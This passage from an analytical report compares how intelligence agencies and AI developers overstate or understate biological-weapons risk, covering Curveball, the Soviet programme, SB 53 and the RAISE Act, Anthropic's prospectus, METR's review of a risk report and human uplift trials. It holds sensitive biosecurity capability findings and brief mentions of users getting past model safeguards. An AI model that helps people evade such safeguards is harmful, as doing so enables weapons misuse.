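Protecting a source is a more respectable reason for silence, since exposure can get people killed. An agency that hides what a good source has told it will make a real programme look smaller. In Curveball's case, secrecy made the threat look larger, because the German service would not let outsiders see how weak its source was.

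Agencies may also grow cautious after a false alarm. In 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal toxins, known as "yellow rain", for use in Southeast Asia. Independent scientists examined samples of the yellow spots, found that they were mostly pollen, and argued that they were bee droppings. The episode gave sceptics a reason to doubt later American charges against Moscow, even those that were correct. After Iraq, the agencies became more careful. Leitenberg dates the vaguer wording about foreign programmes to 2003, and Maples's testimony in 2007 is an example of it. Such wording may be more honest than the old lists, but an agency might also use it just to avoid being proved wrong again, and the public cannot tell which is the case.

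### The Soviet programme, 1989–1992

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a research institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He described a huge network of supposedly civilian laboratories that was developing biological weapons, including plague, in breach of the 1972 convention. For years American officials had publicly accused Moscow of violating the treaty, but they had known little about the scale of the work. The Soviet programme turned out to be "the largest the world had ever seen", according to the foreword to Leitenberg's 2005 study.

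The agencies told their leaders, who kept the details from the public. In May 1990 the American and British ambassadors protested privately in Moscow. President George H. W. Bush and Margaret Thatcher each raised the subject with Mikhail Gorbachev the following month, and the three governments later arranged confidential visits to some of the sites. The US government continued to accuse the Soviet Union of violations in its annual reports to Congress, but it played down the danger by presenting it as much smaller and less certain than Pasechnik's evidence suggested.

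The West had very strong diplomatic reasons to avoid a public scandal. During those months it wanted Gorbachev to accept a united Germany inside NATO, to sign treaties cutting conventional and nuclear forces, and, from August 1990, to support the coalition against Iraq. A scandal could have strengthened his hard-line opponents and made American senators ask why they should approve new arms treaties with a government that was cheating on an old one.

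If the two governments had accused Moscow publicly, they would also have had to act, and they had few good ways to do so. The convention has no inspectors, and its formal remedy is a complaint to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. The governments also had reason to keep quiet because any details they published would have shown the Soviet authorities what Pasechnik had revealed. He did not speak publicly until 1993.

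The two leaders would hardly have confronted Gorbachev over a story they doubted, so disbelief does not explain their silence. They may sincerely have thought that private pressure would work better, and that Gorbachev either did not know everything his military was doing or could not stop it. That view was reasonable at the time, and it also suited everything else they wanted from him. The motive for silence weakened after the Soviet Union collapsed. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, and that September the American, British and Russian governments published a joint statement on ending it. Even then, Washington and London wanted Yeltsin to stay in power too, which gave them reason to accept Russian assurances more readily than they otherwise might have.

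Rovner's theory of why leaders oversell intelligence also explains why they sometimes keep it quiet. George H. W. Bush and Thatcher had committed themselves to working with Gorbachev, and publicizing Pasechnik's account of the Soviet biological weapons program would have damaged that policy. In 2003, George W. Bush and Blair needed publicity for Curveball's account of Iraqi biological weapons to support their own policy. Both accounts came from defectors whom the public could not question. British specialists had questioned Pasechnik in person at length, yet his account stayed secret for years, while Powell presented Curveball's to the world before any American intelligence officer had properly interviewed Curveball.

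## Which mistake costs each of them more?

The long silence about Pasechnik's account shows that a speaker may believe in a danger and still not warn about it. The speaker also has to consider what it would lose by being wrong and what harm the warning itself would do.

### A rule for when to warn

Let p be the speaker's own probability that the danger is real. M is what the speaker loses if it stays silent about a real danger, and F is what it loses if it warns about a danger that doesn't exist. W is what it loses by giving any warning, right or wrong. M, F and W are all losses to the speaker, not to the public.

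Silence costs the speaker pM on average, and a warning costs (1 − p)F + W. The speaker therefore does better by warning when

pM > (1 − p)F + W

which rearranges to

p > (F + W) / (F + M)

Suppose M is 9 and F is 1, so missing a real danger is nine times as bad for the speaker as raising a false alarm. An agency that loses nothing by warning (W = 0) will warn once it thinks the danger is more than 10% likely. A company that would have to delay a launch if it warned (W = 4) will warn only above 50%. If the company instead gains prestige from warning (W = −0.5), it will warn at anything above 5%. M and F are the same in all three cases, so the thresholds differ only because of W.

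In extreme cases, the evidence doesn't affect whether a speaker warns. If W is greater than M, the speaker stays silent even when it is certain of the danger. George H. W. Bush and Thatcher may have been in that position over the Soviet programme in 1990. If a speaker gains more from warning than it would lose from a false alarm, it will warn even when it is sure there is no danger.

The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The formula also treats a warning as a yes-or-no choice, although speakers can hedge. It takes p as given, but a company decides how hard to test, and an agency's analysts may come to believe what suits their superiors. Finally, it treats an organisation as one person, although the analyst who vouched for Curveball had a different stake from the director who briefed senators.

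The most serious omission is probably the chance of discovery, since a speaker incurs M only if somebody finds out that it kept quiet. If that chance is one in ten, the expected value of M falls from 9 to 0.9. The agency's threshold rises from 10% to about 53%, and the company facing a delay never warns.

The public would often choose a different threshold. If a biological attack would do 99 units of harm to society and only 9 to the developer, the public would want the company with the delayed launch to speak up at 5%, not 50%. The public may want an agency to use a higher threshold than the agency would choose, because a false alarm that only embarrasses the agency could lead to a war. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm to the agency but 9 to the public, the public would want the agency to wait for 50%, not 10%. Others bear most of the harm from a company's silence or an agency's false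 alarm, so a company left to itself will tend to warn too late and an agency may warn too early.

Laws and institutions can narrow both gaps by adding to M or to F. The main ones differ in which mistake they punish and in whether anyone has used them:

| Check | Can it punish inflation? | Can it punish playing down? | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, on paper | Yes | No publicly known fine over biorisk |
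| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, on paper | Yes | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Securities law | Mainly when it makes a product look more capable | Yes | Often, but on other subjects |
| Protection for whistleblowers at AI companies | Only where the exaggeration breaks SB 53 | Yes | No publicly known biorisk case |
| Outside review of company risk reports | Possibly | Yes | Has prompted a correction, though not on biology |
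| Inquiries into intelligence failures | Yes | Yes | Repeatedly, but years late |
| Legislative oversight of agencies | Yes | Yes | Regularly, through hearings and reports |
| Recorded dissent in estimates | Exposes it | Exposes it | Routine, but often secret |
| Analytic standards | Yes | Yes | Internal reviews, without fines |

### Laws against false statements

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to a law against inflating biorisk or playing it down. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) explains that developers of the most advanced models may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The largest developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable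 and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers risks from a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon.

Under that wording, a company that invented a danger would break the law just as one that hid a danger would. But only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, and an official with limited staff will probably prioritise companies that hid something dangerous, because a false alarm about a company's own model leaves few obvious victims.

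Legislators also weakened the ban before they passed it. According to an official analysis for the California State Assembly, one amendment exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. This exemption protects precautionary activation, as long as the company is honest about its uncertainty. It also protects an honest underestimate, and it means the state would need evidence of what the company knew, which is mostly in the company's own files. Another amendment excludes risks from information that a model gives in substantially the same form as a public source, so a company doesn't have to count a model repeating a textbook passage as a danger.

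The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. If a new model accounted for only 1% of that revenue, a week's delay would cost about $13 million, thirteen times the maximum fine for a false statement. A fine of this size can't do much to offset W, though the embarrassment of losing such a case might.

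One objection in a LessWrong discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* was that the ban on false statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, because a company that keeps quiet can't make a misleading statement. The formula gives the same result for a company that is free to say nothing. If the law adds 1 to F and nothing to M, the threshold for the company with the delayed launch rises from 50% to about 55%.

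But California requires the largest developers to publish an assessment of catastrophic risk when they release a new model, so a company with a dangerous product must either disclose the danger or risk making a false statement. If the penalty for a false statement adds 1 to both M and F, the company's threshold stays at 50% and the prestige-seeker's rises from 5% to 12.5%. The agency's would rise from 10% to about 17% if such a law applied to it. Equal penalties for the two mistakes move every speaker's threshold towards 50%, which is sensible for discouraging bluster, but 50% is a rather high threshold for a danger as serious as a pandemic.

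The duty to publish doesn't cover risk assessments of models that companies use only internally. According to the California Legislature, a late amendment removed these assessments from the public reports. Companies send summaries of them to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps the summaries confidential. The public therefore can't check whether a company's public tone matches its private assessment, though state officials can.

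New York has copied much of this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 that closely tracks the California law, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It includes a matching ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explained. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as the title and text of *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, make clear, so nobody has yet had to comply with it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* noted that legislators dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections and reduced the fines, although developers must report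 safety incidents within 72 hours. (California allows 15 days.)

Federal consumer law can also apply to the same statements. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may act against companies that deceive their customers. In 2024 it acted against DoNotPay, which had exaggerated its chatbot's ability by advertising it as a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed like one. In October 2026 the commission subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On 26 October, the day Anthropic published its prospectus, the commission demanded testimony from the company's executives, according to Curi (2026), *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. An inquiry into safety incidents is more likely to expose an exaggerated safeguard than an exaggerated danger.

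### What Anthropic told investors

Companies have to write a prospectus more carefully than a blog post because, under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the prospectus misstated or left out an important fact. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them, but they can recover money only if the shares lost value. Someone who bought at a low price because the company exaggerated its dangers would profit when the truth came out, so companies are mainly liable for understating risk.

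Securities law can penalize some exaggerated claims of risk, because a claim that a model is dangerous is also a claim that it is capable. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they did not. A developer that tried to impress investors by falsely claiming its model had a dangerous biological capability would be taking a similar risk.

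Courts also consider whether a risk that a company describes as hypothetical has already occurred. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, over allegations that it had presented a privacy failure as a possibility when executives knew it had already happened. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. Because of cases like this, a lawyer drafting a prospectus will want to know which dangers are still hypothetical.

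Anthropic's wording on biology seems to follow this advice. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company as writing that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic also described its safeguards as "incomplete" and wrote that people had already got round them. According to Nolan, it wrote that misuse in biology could do even more harm than the cyberattacks criminals have carried out with AI.

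This complicates Mowshowitz's complaint that Anthropic played the danger down. He noticed that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and the sentence about catastrophe does begin with "concerns" that unnamed people have raised. The sentence about weapons is much more direct, with "our most capable models" as its subject. So Anthropic told investors roughly what it had told everyone else about biology. But the weapons sentence doesn't distinguish between helping a novice make a known weapon and helping experts design a new one, so readers would learn more from the company's system cards.

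The prospectus also lists the losses Anthropic thinks it would suffer from a mistake, and some of them belong in M. Ortutay reported that the company told investors it would suffer if its safeguards failed to stop an attacker. It added that a serious incident involving any developer's AI could damage the whole industry and bring sweeping regulation. Anthropic would suffer that second loss even if it had warned loudly and a competitor were to blame, so it has a reason to want every developer to be careful but little extra reason to speak up about its own model.

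Nolan reported from the filing that a very large disaster might also exceed what all insurers together could cover. Insurers often make companies safer by charging more for badly run factories or refusing to cover them. If they can't cover the worst biological outcomes, nobody prices that risk, and the company's own losses stop at bankruptcy however many people die.

Other passages concern W. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its public positions on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The company listed investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts and trouble with employees' visas. It also said it expected to keep speaking about AI policy. Companies have legal reasons to mention every conceivable risk, but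 this one was plausible, since President Trump had attacked Amodei online the month before.

The filing also contains evidence for a negative W. Ortutay observed that Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising safety, and its founders presented the share sale as a step towards reducing AI's dangers. Mills pointed to a passage that supports a positive W, in which the company acknowledged that its success depends on having the best models and that their abilities may advance faster than its safety measures. The same document therefore supports both W = 4 and W = −0.5. The sign probably depends on the warning, since talking about danger in general may well attract customers but finding that next month's model needs another two months of work does not.

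The prospectus measures harm to shareholders throughout. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that it had little about the risks to everybody else and argued that AI needs a second prospectus written for the public. He is right about the gap. Securities law makes a company disclose a possible pandemic because of its effect on the share price, which can't fall below zero however much harm the pandemic does to the public.

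### Employees and outside reviewers

Penalties for hiding knowledge depend on somebody revealing it. SB 53 protects certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or some of their own managers, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. Since a false statement about risk breaches the law, an employee who thought the company was exaggerating could also use this route, but probably few would risk their careers to report that their employer is too worried.

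An earlier draft of SB 53 protected contractors, but legislators removed that protection. Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026, three months after the law took effect. A contractor who had noticed this and told the state could not have relied on the law's protection.

Anthropic supported the whistleblower rules and fines when it endorsed the bill. A company with a lot to hide would presumably have been slower to support them.

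Outside review can also make understating a danger more damaging, as happened with Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by the testing organisation METR, examined the company's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. One question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people choosing that answer could each have meant anything from 0% to 49%.

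Five employees at first gave more worrying answers. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they had meant, then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of them had never directly answered the question, judged Anthropic's sentence inaccurate, and expected the company to correct it. METR also thought the survey's title and framing, which presented it as a way of ruling the danger out, might have nudged employees towards reassuring answers, and that contacting only the worried ones could have had the same effect. It saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured the employees.

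METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests, as it found the evidence in the report inadequate. This is a good example of playing down a danger without lying, and of an outsider catching it. Nearly all the problems METR found with the survey made the model look less capable than it might be.

But the review was a limited deterrent. METR didn't examine the two sections on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it didn't, and METR wants future agreements to allow only the redaction of sensitive details. When a company can block a review's publication, readers can't be sure they will hear about the worst mistakes the reviewer finds. Anthropic has since announced that it is giving a METR team access like an employee's and is discussing similar access with other organisations.

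### How agencies answer for mistakes

Official inquiries have investigated both mistakes an agency can make. One commission examined why American agencies had failed to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001, and several more examined why American and British agencies had been wrong about Iraq. The personal consequences were light. George Tenet, who ran the CIA during both failures, resigned in mid-2004, citing personal reasons, and President Bush gave him the Presidential Medal of Freedom that December. John Scarlett, who had chaired the JIC when it assessed Iraq, became head of MI6 the same year.

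The agencies didn't suffer financially either. According to US government figures, intelligence spending rose from $26.7 billion in 1998 to about $80 billion in 2010. Much of that paid for wars and counterterrorism, so the increase doesn't show that Congress rewarded failure, but neither mistake led Congress to cut the agencies' budgets deeply.

For an agency, M and F therefore mostly reflect reputation and pride, which still seem to affect behaviour. Suppose the shock of 2001 raised M from 9 to 19. The warning threshold falls from 10% to 5%, and analysts start to report things they would once have ignored. Now suppose M returns to 9 but the Iraq inquiries raise F from 1 to 4. The threshold rises to 31%, and the same analysts become more cautious about issuing warnings on the same evidence. An outsider who saw only the public warnings might conclude that the foreign threat had shrunk.

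Legislative oversight gives elected politicians access to evidence the public can't see. American law requires the agencies to keep two congressional committees informed. In September 2002 Democratic senators demanded the formal estimate on Iraq, which the agencies produced in about three weeks. The Washington Post later reported that no more than six senators, and a handful of representatives, had read beyond its five-page summary before Congress voted to authorise war. Oversight can punish either mistake, but legislators can't notice one if they haven't read the evidence.

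Intelligence agencies can record a disagreement in the estimate itself. The Air Force, which knew most about drones, did this in October 2002 when it rejected the view that Iraq was developing small unmanned aircraft mainly to spread chemical and biological agents. Readers of the secret estimate could see the objection, but the Senate Intelligence Committee later found that the public version had left it out. The option to dissent didn't help with the most important biological claim, that Iraq had biological weapons, because no agency disputed it.

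In a worse case, in Britain, Brian Jones, who led the defence ministry's chemical and biological intelligence analysts, put his reservations about the government's dossier in writing in September 2002. His superiors overruled him, relying on a new report that was too secret for him to see, so he was little better able to challenge it than someone outside the government. MI6 withdrew the report the following July because it no longer trusted the source.

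After Iraq, Congress created a director of national intelligence responsible for keeping analysis objective and independent of politics. The director's office issued standards for analysts in 2007 and revised them in 2015. Analysts must describe how good their sources are, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and point out when a judgment differs from an earlier one. Some words have defined probability ranges, such as 55% to 80% for "likely". The 2002 claims about mobile laboratories, which supposedly had multiple sources, would have failed several of these requirements.

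The standards apply equally to exaggeration and understatement, so they are fairer than most of the checks on AI companies. No law requires a company to attach a number to "cannot rule out" or "significantly help". But the standards are enforced internally, by reviewers who work for the director and score samples of finished reports. The public rarely sees the reports or the scores.

An encouraging sign that the changes after Iraq mattered came in December 2007, when the agencies published a high-confidence judgment that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. This undercut a president who had spent years warning about Iran, and the International Atomic Energy Agency later reached a broadly similar view of when the organised effort ended. But the agencies may have become more afraid of another false alarm than of a missed weapon, and the formula can't separate that explanation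 from better analysis.

### Who pays for the remedy, and who can object

An agency almost never bears the consequences of the action that follows its warning, which fall on soldiers, taxpayers and the people of the accused country. It may lose a source if it reveals too much, but otherwise its W is close to zero. This is the main reason to expect a lower threshold from an agency than from a company. The leader who publishes the warning can face a much larger W, as Bush and Thatcher did in 1990.

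When an AI company restricts its own model, the restrictions burden both the company and its customers. Mowshowitz described the third quarter of 2026 as a difficult period for Anthropic, and gave its policy of keeping customers' data for its Fable model as one of several reasons. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) explained that Anthropic had at first required this storage so that it could monitor business use for safety. By September it had introduced a way to monitor use without storing the data. Anthropic's revenue doesn't show how much the safeguards cost it, because customers also disliked some of its models and OpenAI had released a good competitor.

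An AI company's customers can complain and move to another company, which puts steady pressure on W, all of it towards less alarm. Intelligence agencies face no equivalent pressure, because the people affected by their mistakes, such as residents of Baghdad, are not customers who can leave.

Competitors are a less useful check than one might expect, because they have reason to avoid commenting on each other's risks. They have the skill to test a public model and a motive to expose exaggeration, since another company's warnings may lead to new rules for them too. But a competitor that called a model harmless would look reckless if the model proved dangerous. One that accused another company of understating a danger would invite questions about its own, often similar, product.

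The agency's closest equivalent to a competitor is the accused government, whose denials are almost worthless as evidence because a guilty state would issue them too. Other agencies and allied services are more credible, though in the case of Iraq several of them were also relying on Curveball. Inspectors can contradict a warning if the accused state lets them in, but that is of little use if nobody with power has a reason to wait. On 7 March 2003 Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, told the Security Council that they had looked for mobile production facilities and found no evidence of banned activity. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

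### Warnings that cost the speaker something

American courts usually refuse to hear second-hand statements, but they make an exception when the absent speaker said something that damaged their own interests, on the grounds that a sensible person wouldn't say such a thing unless they believed it. Economists call a more general version of this idea costly signalling. Michael Spence developed it in 1973 using the example of education. A signal is informative when it is harder for a pretender to send than for an honest sender, because the pretender then won't bother to send it.

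The formula shows how much difference the cost can make. Suppose that the speaker's own probability is accurate, and that before hearing from it a listener thinks every value of p from 0 to 100% equally likely. With M at 9 and F at 1, the listener can work out the average probability of danger after a warning and after silence:

| Speaker | Warns above | Average probability after a warning | Average probability after silence |
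|---|---|---|---|
| Gains prestige from warning (W = −0.5) | 5% | 52.5% | 2.5% |
| Pays nothing to warn (W = 0) | 10% | 55% | 5% |
| Must delay a launch (W = 4) | 50% | 75% | 25% |

The more a speaker stands to lose by warning of a risk, the more credible its warnings are and the less reassuring its silence is. Someone who thinks Anthropic's main incentive is to avoid launch delays should therefore take its warnings very seriously and treat its all-clears with some suspicion. A critic who thinks it profits from alarm should give more weight to its all-clears than to its warnings. It would be inconsistent to dismiss both the warnings and the all-clears.

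The block on biology in Fable 5 is better evidence of what Anthropic believed than its chief executive's signature on the DNA-screening letter, because other companies would pay for the screening. A warning that would lead to restrictions only on competitors can be even weaker evidence, because the speaker gains whether or not the danger exists.

Many proposals would both burden the company that makes them and give it an advantage. In its June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic asked for a law that would make the largest developers test their models for help with biological weapons, among other dangers, and answer to a government agency with the power to act on the results. Anthropic would have to obey too, although, as with SB 53, the burden would probably be heavier for competitors that currently do less. Safeguards that the company adopts alone when no law is in prospect, and keeps when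 competitors don't follow, are more convincing evidence that it takes the risk seriously.

AI companies take comparatively little risk when they report misuse. When Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons, it was describing other people's conduct and indirectly advertising its own vigilance. The claim may well be true, but Anthropic's willingness to make it adds little to its credibility.

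Governments can also show that they believe their own warnings by taking risks to act on them, though they may still be wrong about the danger. In December 2002 George W. Bush ordered the vaccination of about half a million military personnel against smallpox, partly for fear that Iraq or terrorists had the virus, and he took the vaccine himself. The vaccine was old and had known dangers, and some recipients developed inflammation of the heart. Few leaders would do this for a threat they had made up, so it is good evidence that the fear was sincere. After the invasion of Iraq, American investigators found no evidence that the country had a smallpox weapon.

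## Can outsiders re-test a model's biological abilities, and what have they found?

An AI company can sincerely believe in a danger and be wrong, as George W. Bush was about smallpox. But its claims are easier to check than his were, because it sells access to its model and outsiders can give the model their own tasks. A re-test is when outsiders do this to check the developer's claims.

Published outside tests suggest that the models of mid-2025 helped novices a great deal with biology tasks on a computer, but at most modestly with biology in a laboratory. Outsiders have published very little about the biological abilities of the models on sale at the end of 2026.

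### How a re-test works

A tester first needs a claim specific enough to turn out false. "This model is dangerous" is too vague. "This model helps people with basic training to do laboratory work that they could not do with the internet alone" specifies a user, a task and an alternative, so a tester can recruit such people and see how they do. Re-testing works for capability claims like this one but not for claims about misuse, because running the model again doesn't show what particular customers did.

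The tester then needs the model. Anyone can pay to use most commercial models, but refusals can lower the public version's scores, so measuring ability properly requires a version with the safeguards off. The developer has to supply that version unless the model is open-weight. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used both routes for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Its capability tests used versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models without their outer layer of safeguards. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers.

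To avoid weak elicitation, CAISI followed Z.ai's recommended settings and made sure it could reproduce two of Z.ai's published scores. It found that leaving out Z.ai's short instruction on formatting answers lowered mathematics scores by 5 to 10%, so a tester who didn't know about the instruction would have underestimated the model.

The simplest test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers that the tester can also give to human experts. It is quick, and the tester can repeat it on every new model, but it usually measures what the model can do alone. Measuring uplift, or how much the model helps people, takes a human trial. The tester randomly assigns people to use either the model and the internet or only the internet, then gives everyone the same tasks. Without random assignment, more motivated or capable people might choose the model, and the tester would wrongly credit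 the model for their better results.

Finally, the tester compares the result with the developer's claims. Z.ai had said that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI tested the model on programming tasks it had written and kept private, so the model could not have been trained on them. GLM-5.2 scored well below the older Opus 4.6. Nobody seems to have published such a direct contradiction of a company's claim about biology.

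### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest human trial in a real laboratory comes from Active Site, a research nonprofit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes 153 participants, recruited around Boston, who had at most two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half were in biological subjects. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025.

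All 153 participants took a four-hour class in using AI models before being randomly split into two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, running without safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

Three of the five tasks were the core steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. The researchers chose a harmless virus and used unrelated materials for each task, so nobody came close to making anything dangerous. Participants received a goal but no method, and had to choose the supplies they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

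Hong and colleagues had announced in advance that their main measure would be the share of people who completed all three core tasks. The percentages for single tasks are from Active Site's summary:

| Task | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing virus particles (core) | 18% | 12% |
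| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring the amount of RNA in a sample | 10% | 7% |

The difference on the main measure was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). If the models had no effect, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to them about three times in four.

Other results suggested a modest benefit. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, and a larger share of that group reached the step in question for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where people with models succeeded about six days sooner. Their higher success rate on that task just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). The difference was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (80% against 62.5%, P = 0.025), but that comparison is less reliable because the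 models may have affected who kept coming.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI access may have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it, but an effect much above 2.6 times is unlikely. On the main measure alone, the interval was wider, from 0.24 to 2.62.

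### How much the null result rules out

The trial turned out to be too small to answer its main question. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the group with models to complete the core tasks, and recruited enough people to have a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Because so few people finished, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds (about 12% of the group with models finishing) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (about 17%).

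Four of the nine people who finished were in the group with models, which allows a rough estimate of how much the result should change a reader's view. If the models made no difference, each finisher was about equally likely to come from either group, and the chance of exactly four coming from the group with models was about 24%. If the models doubled the odds of finishing, each finisher had about a two-in-three chance of coming from that group, and the chance of exactly four was about 10%. A reader who had thought these two possibilities equally likely should now give the doubling a probability of about 30%. If the choice were instead between no difference and a tripling, the tripling would get about 14%.

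By the standard sample-size formula, a trial would need about 870 people to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of a 6.6% completion rate, nearly six times as many as Active Site had. It could use fewer people if participants had longer to work and more of them finished.

The trial's conditions could make the risk look higher or lower than it is. Participants did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, and the researchers had simplified some of the work, so finishing all the tasks was still far from being able to make a weapon. But a determined attacker could work for longer than eight weeks and ask other people for help, which the trial's rules forbade. Five participants finished without AI, so some novices could already do the work.

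The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, funded the study along with two charitable funders, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that approved publication, and employees of six AI companies helped with the design or operations. It is hard to say which way any influence from these groups would have pushed the results, because evidence of uplift would have helped justify Anthropic's new protections, while all the companies stood to benefit from a finding that models did not help novices.

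The design left little room for interference. An independent statistician randomly assigned participants to groups, and the researchers fixed their analysis plan before learning who was in which group. After the trial ended, they relaxed the criterion for success at producing virus particles, but they did so before they knew the groups and applied the new criterion to everyone.

### Novices at a computer

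A trial published the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), had a very different result. In it, 57 novices were given difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models got about 17% right, and those with only the internet got about 5%.

The researchers described this as 4.16 times more accurate. Since 17 divided by 5 is 3.4, 4.16 is probably an odds ratio. Their 95% interval, 2.63 to 6.87, is certainly for an odds ratio. The gain is large on either measure. On SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 28%, novices without them scored 5%, and expert virologists who could use the internet but not AI scored 22%. Experts still did better on a test of molecular biology.

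Models alone often scored higher than novices using them. On the molecular biology test, for example, models alone scored 49%, while novices with models scored 25%. The novices were evidently rejecting or misusing some good answers, so people better at using the same models might gain more.

Thinking A.I.des' *Novice Uplift*, a blog post written with help from several AI models, objects that 17% is still a poor score and that only one of the eight sets of tasks, a long virology exercise, was clearly relevant to weapons. The first objection is weak because the questions were too hard for most experts. The second is stronger, since novices did no better on the virology exercise with models (53%) than without them (58%). But that exercise is poor evidence either way, because Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the most important scientific paper, accidentally left out part of the instructions,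 and found that models sometimes refused to help.

The blogger is also right about safeguards. Zhang and colleagues reported that 89.6% of participants with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past them, and concluded that safeguards hardly hindered misuse. But if most of the questions were too harmless to trigger a safeguard, participants would rarely have encountered one.

The study had other weaknesses. Ten people answered the six sets of shorter questions, switching between working with and without models, and everyone knew which condition they were in. These flaws probably cast more doubt on the size of the gain than on whether there was one.

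### Tests by governments and SecureBio

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested more than 30 leading models, often with the developers' cooperation. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says that models first beat biologists with PhDs on its open-ended biology questions in early 2024. By 2025, the best models scored up to 60% higher than the experts. On questions about fixing failed experiments, the best models scored almost 90% higher than human experts, who scored 44% in biology.

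AISI also ran a trial in which people without a scientific background wrote instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Those with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible set (interval 2.8 to 7.9). This agrees well with Zhang and colleagues, though both studies measured only what people could write. AISI separately had scientists test some instructions written entirely by models and found that they could work.

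AISI's findings on practical work seem more alarming than Active Site's. AISI wrote that in its internal studies novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But it gave no figure for people without a model, and some of them might have succeeded too, as some people in Active Site's internet group did. The heavier users may also have done better because they were more persistent, since people who keep trying will ask more questions and finish more tasks. Hong and colleagues found no link between heavier use and success at growing cells.

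AISI did not name the models it tested, so its results describe the industry as a whole and cannot confirm or contradict any one company's statement. In 2026, AISI's published capability tests of named models mainly covered hacking. Its biology posts that October were about specialised biological AI tools.

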